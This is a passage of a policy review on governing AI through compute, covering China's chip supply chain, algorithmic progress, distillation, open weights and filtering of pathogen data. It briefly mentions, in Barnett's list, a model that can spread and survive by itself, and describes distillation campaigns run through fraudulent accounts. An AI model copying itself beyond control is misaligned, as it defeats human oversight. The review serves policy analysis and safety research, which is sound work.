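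Progress on these items has been slow. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic producers hold less than 1 percent of the market for DUV photoresists, and says research on EUV photoresists has barely begun. According to TrendForce, leaders of the Chinese chip industry said in February 2026 that the United States was still holding the country back in design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, especially EUV. They proposed a trial production line for 7 nm chips using only Chinese equipment. This is a modest goal, and the AI Futures Project considers it consistent with its forecast.

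China has done much better with other chipmaking machines. Tom's Hardware gives these figures, from China's semiconductor industry association, for the domestic share of equipment purchases by Chinese factories in 2025:

| Equipment | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| All types | 35%, up from about 10% three years earlier |
| Etching and film deposition | Over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
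| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, became the fifth largest in the world by sales. The memory company YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before Washington restricted it in 2022, and is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese machines.

People who think the controls bought time point to lithography and memory. Without the controls, SMIC could have bought EUV machines and Huawei could have kept buying HBM. Huawei's best chip in 2026 does half as many calculations per second as a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, a lag of about four years. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts the lag at about five years. Huawei was already behind Nvidia before the controls, so some of the lag would exist anyway. But Epoch AI attributes much of it to the controls, and expects Huawei's chips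 to stay three to four years behind through 2030.

The opposing argument is that export controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. China had been trying to build lithography machines since 2002, but its chipmakers bought ASML's because they worked better, and the leading Chinese toolmaker sold them almost none of its DUV machines. Toolmakers need to run their machines in a working factory to find the faults, and the controls pushed Chinese chipmakers to give them that access. Beijing has since required at least half of the equipment for new production capacity to be Chinese. Some conclude that selling China more chips would keep it dependent. Bresnick (2026) warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Washington's relaxation of chip controls may sacrifice a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability.

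Export controls have both slowed China's chipmaking and spurred domestic competitors, but the balance differs by stage. In etching and deposition, the controls probably sped up the growth of Chinese competitors that now sell in large volumes. In EUV and HBM, they have so far set China back much more than they have helped it develop its own technology. The HBM chokepoint is likely to weaken first, because CXMT already has factories and only has to improve its yields, whereas China's EUV machines do not yet work.

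Researchers could better estimate how much the controls contributed to the growth of Chinese competitors by comparing types of equipment, as Alfaro and colleagues compared industries that depended on rare earths. If the controls created the competitors, the Chinese share should have risen faster after 2022 for machines that foreign companies could no longer sell to China than for similar machines that they still could. Purchases since the end of 2025 are less useful for this comparison because Beijing's 50 percent rule applies to all types of equipment. Sales outside China would also be informative, since customers there can choose Western machines and have no such quota.

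For lithography, the best evidence will come from chip factories. Outsiders would learn more from wafers made on Aishengna's machines, with published speeds and yields, than from another prototype. If SMIC is making 7 nm chips on them in quantity by about 2030, the controls on DUV machines will have gained much less time than the AI Futures Project expected. It would also matter whether Chinese chipmakers kept buying domestic machines if the Netherlands lifted its restrictions. After China ended its rare-earth quotas in 2015, foreign companies lost interest in replacing Chinese supplies. Chinese chipmakers might not return to ASML as readily, because they would have reason to expect the restrictions to return.

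## Algorithms, distillation and open models

A developer with better algorithms can train the same model on fewer chips, and anyone who copies a finished model does not have to train it at all. Both weaken controls on compute, even when governments guard chips and chipmaking machines well. Algorithms are also hard to control, because ideas spread whenever researchers publish, talk to colleagues or change jobs.

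### How fast the need for compute falls

Researchers define algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given ability. If progress is threefold a year, a model that took 9 units of compute two years ago would take 1 today, and a developer that still uses 9 units gets a better model. Researchers multiply compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". Algorithms that are ten times as efficient therefore make up for losing nine-tenths of one's chips, as long as rivals do not have the same algorithms.

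*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest and highest estimates cover different periods and use different methods. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

The low figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted an equation linking the performance of 231 models to their dates and training compute. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95 percent interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The equation falsely assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to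 nine times slower.

The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a combined benchmark score. For each score level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on an average with subjective weights. Lines like these often pass through only a handful of models, and a few in the wider literature imply absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year.

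The newer figure also includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models helps as much as using ten times the compute in the main stage of training, although such models cost more to run. Later developers can also train on answers from stronger models, which reduces the compute they need without any new algorithm. Some developers tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

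Better data probably explains a good part of the rest. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 paper, reviews the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He calls the evidence shoddy but estimates progress of about 10-fold a year for all training compute.

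| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Training with fixed data and model size |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8-fold | The main stage of training, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | All training |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | All training, for models reaching a level that others had already reached, 2023–2025 |

The higher figures are more relevant to governing compute, because a regulator worried about a small group reaching a known capability cares about everything that reduces the compute needed, including better data and training on another model's outputs.

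### A threshold that stands still

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, the European Union's threshold. If the requirement falls *g*-fold each year, it reaches 10^23 FLOP after

years = log(100) / log(*g*)

This gives nearly ten years at 1.6-fold progress, 4.2 years at 3-fold, 2 years at 10-fold and just over a year at 60-fold.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s 29 days. For 10^23 FLOP, 100 H100s would take the same time, and a single eight-chip server would take a year. The American rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre rent about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, enough to perform 10^23 FLOP in under four days.

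Because training runs keep growing, legislators have to raise a compute threshold over time if they want it to cover only the leading developers. They have to lower it to guard against a particular ability, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

Controlling who can reach a fixed level of ability is harder than controlling who can reach the frontier. Only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and the data centres they use are hard to hide. As the compute needed for a given ability falls, more people can afford it, and the equipment they need becomes too small to find. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would apply to many universities and start-ups, and a regulator would still miss anyone who used a hundred unregistered chips.

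### Better algorithms also help the leaders

The usual reply is that the leaders keep their advantage as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips improved. The performance effect is that everyone gets more for the same money, including those who spend the most. The biggest spenders should therefore still discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and a government that oversees them can address the most severe risks for a time.

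The argument is weaker where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can stay far ahead at that task. If an AI system is already good enough to help someone make a pathogen, the existence of a better one is little comfort. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to build defences before the ability spreads, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

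Their argument also bears more on who leads than on how long the lead lasts. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both have the same algorithms, and both increase their compute fourfold a year, about the recent rate for notable models. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the follower is 11 months behind. If they improve 10-fold a year, effective compute grows 40-fold and the lag is seven and a half months. The leader has ten times the follower's effective compute in both cases, but faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

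### Do the gains need large scale?

If new algorithms worked best on large amounts of compute, small developers would benefit less from them, and limits on compute would be more durable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They swapped out its components one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

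Most changes individually saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain stayed below 100 times. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implies a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

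Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9 times at a low performance level to 29 times at a higher one. They extrapolated the trend to 2023 training budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing a budget between model size and data together account for 88 percent of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, they estimated a gain of perhaps 20 times over the decade, less than the improvement in chips alone.

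They conclude that algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones and that limits on compute may also slow algorithmic progress. The evidence is thin. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the result depends on extending a trend across five orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on data or post-training and tested no innovations from after 2023. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI looked for the same effect in 231 models and found that changes in how performance scales with compute and data had contributed very little.

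Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, their finding does little to protect a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They calculate the 3,360-fold gain at a budget below 10^23 FLOP, so a group with a hundred H100s, enough for a training run of that size, would get most of the benefit. Their finding does give some protection against people with only a few chips.

Their other result, which matters more for the future, is that much of the measured progress came from putting more compute into a design that already existed, so progress could slow down if nobody finds another design as good. One example is mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into specialised parts, only a few of which work on each word. These models seem to improve by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM as developers make them larger, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

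### What it takes to invent an algorithm

Limits on compute could also slow progress by restricting the experiments researchers can run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. A quarter of the innovations used almost no compute in total because they only rearranged the arithmetic, although some of those needed a lot of hardware for a short test.

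Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

This count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and it covers only what open developers published. The leading companies' secret work may need far more compute. Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, even MiniMax and Zhipu in China, which have the least to spare. The operations used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the typical project in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. But people with less compute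 would probably waste less of it.

Barnett counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that a few matter far more than the rest. But the most important one, the Transformer, was among those that took the least compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could do the same computation today in a little over a day. So limits on compute probably do much more to stop people from exploiting an idea than from having it.

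### How long secrets last

Companies can restrict algorithms by not publishing them, and the leading American companies now keep many of their methods secret. The evidence suggests that this delays rivals by months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, several other developers had their own within months. Knowing that something is possible helps rivals a good deal, because they then put their effort into it.

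Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Regulators learn about new methods largely from published research, and inspectors can't count the ideas inside a company the way they can count chips.

### DeepSeek's efficiency

The Chinese company DeepSeek became the best-known example of getting more from less computing power. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its rise. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the export controls began. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which it said had taken 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion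 in market value in one day.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the chips, staff or earlier experiments. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.6 billion on servers. CSIS judged that the innovations were real, since Western researchers had reproduced them, and that the efficiency gain was roughly in line with existing trends. American companies had already found some of the same methods and kept them private, but it was surprising that a Chinese company had made these advances so soon.

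DeepSeek's figures also show how a threshold can miss a capable model. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, 2.8 million H800 hours would come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for R1. That is less than half the European threshold. R1 came close to the American model o1 on some tests, but Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is ten times as high, well above the threshold.

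R1's success therefore weakens the case for compute thresholds more than the case for chip controls. Many of DeepSeek's methods worked around the slow chip-to-chip links of the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the October 2023 rule. DeepSeek may also have had banned chips. SemiAnalysis claimed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, and some Chinese news reports said that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. A developer with the same methods and more chips could have trained a more capable model. CSIS notes that American companies used their own efficiency gains to build larger models.

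### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets around both the chip controls and the stronger developer's secrecy. A developer sends a leading model many difficult questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them. The method is legal in itself, and AI companies commonly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

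Chinese developers have written openly about using US models' answers to train their own. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and built 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on the method could stifle original work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the answer to one expensive question can be reused.

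How much compute this saves is uncertain. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho doubts that smaller companies can invent better algorithms faster than the leaders, who have more compute for experiments and pay more for talent. Copying published methods helps, but the leaders can copy too. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps companies that are behind. Ho tentatively guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

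Distilled models lose more of the original's ability as they get smaller. DeepSeek trained several small models on answers from R1 and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 71.5 percent, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do worse on everyday tasks than on benchmarks. Developers who want a model that reasons well in many situations probably still have to let it learn by trial and error, which takes compute of their own.

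### The crackdown of 2026

American companies began publishing accusations of distillation in early 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June.

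These numbers help to explain why distillation is hard to stop. Alibaba's alleged total works out at about 13 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might have. Catching such accounts requires looking for patterns across thousands of them, and stricter identity checks would put off honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Copying also takes little data. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even at $25 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost only $2.5 million.

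In an April White House memo, science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last once companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's newer name), according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is common practice, that American companies do it too, and that China would retaliate if Washington used it as a pretext against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

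The American measures seem to be having some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the November rule on renting chips, are delaying new models from Z.AI and DeepSeek. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) relays an American news report that the two measures could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. The two measures took effect at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

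Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, the gap should widen noticeably in 2027 even for Chinese companies that still have plenty of chips. Ho's analysis points to a smaller effect, because distillation only partly made up for the shortage of compute.

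Companies could go further by offering their best models only to selected customers. That would make distillation much harder, but the leading developers earn their money by selling access. Restricting access also can't recover answers that rivals have already collected. Still, an American company can see some evidence of distillation because it has the accounts, questions and payment records, whereas a smuggled chip leaves it with nothing to examine. The company loses control only when others have the model itself.

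### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run, change and share the model. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of thirteen H100s. A working system needs slightly more chips than that, which is still too few for a regulator to find.

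Open models are also close behind closed ones. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Most of the leading open models now come from China, whereas they used to come from Meta (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*). In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

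Open models therefore spread an ability much faster than algorithmic progress does. By the calculation above, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes two to four years to come within reach of someone with a hundred chips. If an open model matches the frontier after four months, that person can have the ability then without training a model. General benchmarks may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so the delay for those could be longer than four months. But it is unlikely to be years as long as well-funded companies keep releasing their best models openly.

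Compute still matters after a model's weights are released. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing weights does not spread an ability on a large scale, because running many copies still takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford. A regulator could watch the large data centres where someone might run thousands of copies of a dangerous model, for example to send fraudulent messages in bulk. This would not help against harms that take only one copy, such as advice on making a weapon. Open weights also help countries that are short of Nvidia chips. Tao reports that free software can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights are published, on several of Huawei's systems.

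Governments have done little to control weights directly. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not cover open-weight models. A similar rule could stop a company from moving its weights to a data centre in a risky country, and would give prosecutors another charge against someone who steals weights, but it could not control weights that are already public.

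A government can therefore act only before release. It could require testing or forbid the release of models above some level of danger, but only where it has authority over the developer. Neither the US nor the EU can order a Chinese company to keep its weights private. The Chinese government could, and Chinese companies have changed their release policies before. Baidu began opening its models after DeepSeek's success, and Alibaba has recently shown signs of releasing fewer open models.

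### Which losses governments could reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI development if they later decided to. He imagines an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres, and restricts research that would undermine the threshold. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could defeat such an agreement and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

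| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need far less training compute; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, or the release of one that can spread and survive by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training spread over many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world or a war between the United States and China |
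| Reversible | Ways of defeating the monitoring of chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of credible penalties |

Training across several sites lets developers use smaller data centres that are harder to notice, but it does not reduce the total compute they need.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help build a model that would, or be modified to do either. Training such a model is enough to create a lasting problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. During training, the developer keeps many copies on different chips and saves the weights at many stages. The rival government would have to monitor all the chips that could run the model, a much larger task than watching a few training sites.

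These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, but the general pattern is convincing. Hidden chips wear out, and newer ones overtake them, so an untracked stock loses importance over several years if governments track everything produced afterwards. A published algorithm or set of weights, however, lasts indefinitely. Better algorithms also let the remaining hidden chips do more.

It is less clear when governments should act. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and so recommends acting early. But that reasoning applies equally well at any date, so governments can't use it to decide how much to give up today. Barnett's answer is to begin with measures that require little sacrifice and do not slow AI, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor chips. Governments could justify most of these on other grounds,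 including the enforcement of existing export controls.

### Objections to restricting research

Restricting research is the most contentious part of Barnett's plan. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be needed to restrain AI for more than a few months, and would limit them to work that makes AI more capable in general or easier to train on scattered chips. Governments could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, so a secret programme that recruited many of them might attract attention.

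Such a rule would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. If half of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, inspectors would have no building to look for and would depend on what people were willing to tell them. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and governments that won't open their military data centres are unlikely to open classified research programmes. Tracking researchers would also become less useful if AI systems did research themselves.

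The line between permitted and forbidden research would also be hard to draw. The same savings that let a small group train a dangerous model make harmless ones cheaper, and some methods, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, make models both safer to use and more capable. A ban broad enough to work would delay benefits as well as risks, a trade-off Barnett considers worthwhile. American researchers would probably also challenge it in court, as Daniel Bernstein did with the licensing of encryption software.

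Imperfect restrictions on algorithm research could still be useful. Suppose governments held training at or below 10^25 FLOP. At 10-fold progress a year, a model trained at the limit would have 100 times as much effective compute after two years. If restrictions slowed progress to 3-fold, the same gain would take a little over four years. But the estimate of 10-fold progress includes better data and distillation, which the restrictions might not affect, so the extra time could be much shorter. The case for such restrictions depends on how dangerous models just below the limit are likely to be, and on whether two more years would be enough to make them safe.

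## Data, and the case of pathogen data

Training data has the same weakness as algorithms and open weights, because anyone who holds a copy can easily make another. The first stage of training takes trillions of tokens of text. At about four bytes each, ten trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Much of the text comes from public web pages, and companies and universities around the world already hold copies, so a government that wanted to restrict the text would have to find every copy. Data on dangerous pathogens is a better candidate for a chokepoint, especially data that nobody has collected yet.

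### Text has become less of a limit

A shortage of text could have made it a chokepoint. Researchers at Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out before 2026, and in 2024 that the largest training datasets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The date in the first forecast has passed and models have kept improving, partly because developers now rely more on other kinds of data.

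*The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the data each stage of training needs. Fine-tuning, which follows the first stage, takes only millions of curated examples. Reinforcement learning takes millions of problems with solutions, or practice environments in which a model tries things and receives a score. Models can write many of these examples themselves, and distillation supplies more. This works best where a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. The forecasts that human text will run out may still prove right, but running out would now matter less. ARI, however, thinks a lack of new, good data increasingly constrains developers.

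Private data, such as a company's code or customer records, is easier to withhold. But thousands of companies hold such data, and a developer refused by one can usually go to another. China requires government approval before certain datasets leave the country, and ARI wants the United States to tighten its own rules on sensitive data going to China. Such rules might deny a rival some useful data without preventing it from training a general model.

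### What copyright restricts

Copyright gives the owners of text a legal way to refuse its use in AI training. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that AI companies had made fair use of copyrighted works in training, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but distinguished that tool from generative AI. The Rio Times reported all of these outcomes in a November 2026 survey of the cases. The outcomes have made some text riskier or more expensive to use, and some publishers now sell licences, but large developers still train on text.

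ARI counted at least 47 copyright suits over AI training in the United States and about five in China, where the Communist Party could end them. Copyright would be a poor safety tool even if courts enforced it strictly everywhere. Copyright owners decide whether to sue, and they can settle for money. Copyright also protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so a publisher could not use it to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

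### Biological models

Some AI models learn from biological data much as language models learn from text. A genome model learns to predict the next nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA, in a sequence. A protein model does something similar with the building blocks of proteins. Researchers use these models to identify mutations that cause disease and to design new proteins, and the same abilities might help someone design a more dangerous virus. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), such tools will probably still need large biological datasets in the future.

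Protein models need far less compute than the leading general models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the European threshold, so a regulator who looked only at compute would miss it.

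*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed two triggers for oversight of biological models. One was a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for models trained on very large amounts of biological data. The other applied at lower levels of compute if the developer used especially sensitive data that was not widely accessible.

### What Evo 2 left out

The best-known decision to withhold biological data concerns Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built with Nvidia and several universities. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) describes training the model on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, using over 2,000 H100s for several months. Three months on 2,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so even the largest biological model of its time probably fell below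 the European compute threshold.

The developers published the weights, the code and the training data. Since they could not supervise anyone who downloaded the model, they excluded from the training data pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, including animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) notes that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

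The decision applied only to Evo 2's developers. The makers of the protein model ESM3-open also removed viral data, using their own criteria, and Google DeepMind blocks predictions for certain viral proteins on its AlphaFold 3 website. The developers of *Protein Set Transformer*, a model trained on viruses, judged its risk low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes LucaVirus, a language model built specifically for viruses. No outside body checks whether these judgements are consistent.

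### Filtering hazardous knowledge from training

Several groups have tested the same idea on language models by training one model on ordinary data and another on data with a subject removed.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained a classifier to score documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those that scored above a cut-off. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to hazardous biology, more than 8 percent of the total. A milder version sent some flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

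Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from training data, since a harmless document may contain a few sensitive lines. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

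| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Effect on that subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Documents about weapons of mass destruction | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%) | No significant loss |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents about hazardous biology | About the level of guessing when the model saw no answer choices | No loss observed |
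| Rathi and Radford | Words and phrases about medicine | About the level of guessing on two sets of medical exam questions | No noticeable loss |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins, from protein models | Filtered models gained 36% as much from greater size as unfiltered ones | Filtered models gained 99% as much |

Chen and colleagues report that their filter removed 33 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, but the unfiltered model had only a small advantage, so the absolute reduction was small. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard test of hazardous biology, and they used harder versions that prevent such shortcuts. Even these versions test knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

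Rathi and Radford's most useful finding is that data filtering has a greater effect on larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in compute, though this effect also grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models. The trend may not continue to frontier models, because the largest language model Rathi and Radford tested had 1.8 billion parameters.

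These exclusions have withstood later tampering better than safeguards added after training, but Maiwald and colleagues conclude that someone with modest resources and the relevant data can still undo them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which abilities, and recommends combining filtering with other safeguards.

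Filtering also keeps knowledge from legitimate users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument", because a developer that wants one model for vetted virologists and another for everyone else has to train two models. Anthropic and AE Studio tested an alternative in which the model stores each sensitive subject in a separate module that the developer can delete. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, but Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either method to separate.

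### Access levels for new data

If leaving data out of a model's training works only while that data is unavailable, access to the data matters more than any one developer's choice to exclude it. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data after a 2025 meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels.

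| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
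| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural virus | Advance screening |

The rules would cover only newly created data. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a secure computing environment, sending their programs to the data and taking out only results that someone had checked. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way for medical records. If a researcher trained a model on the most hazardous data, the weights would also have to stay in the secure environment. Nobody has yet run such an environment for large-scale AI training, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one so that small laboratories can comply.

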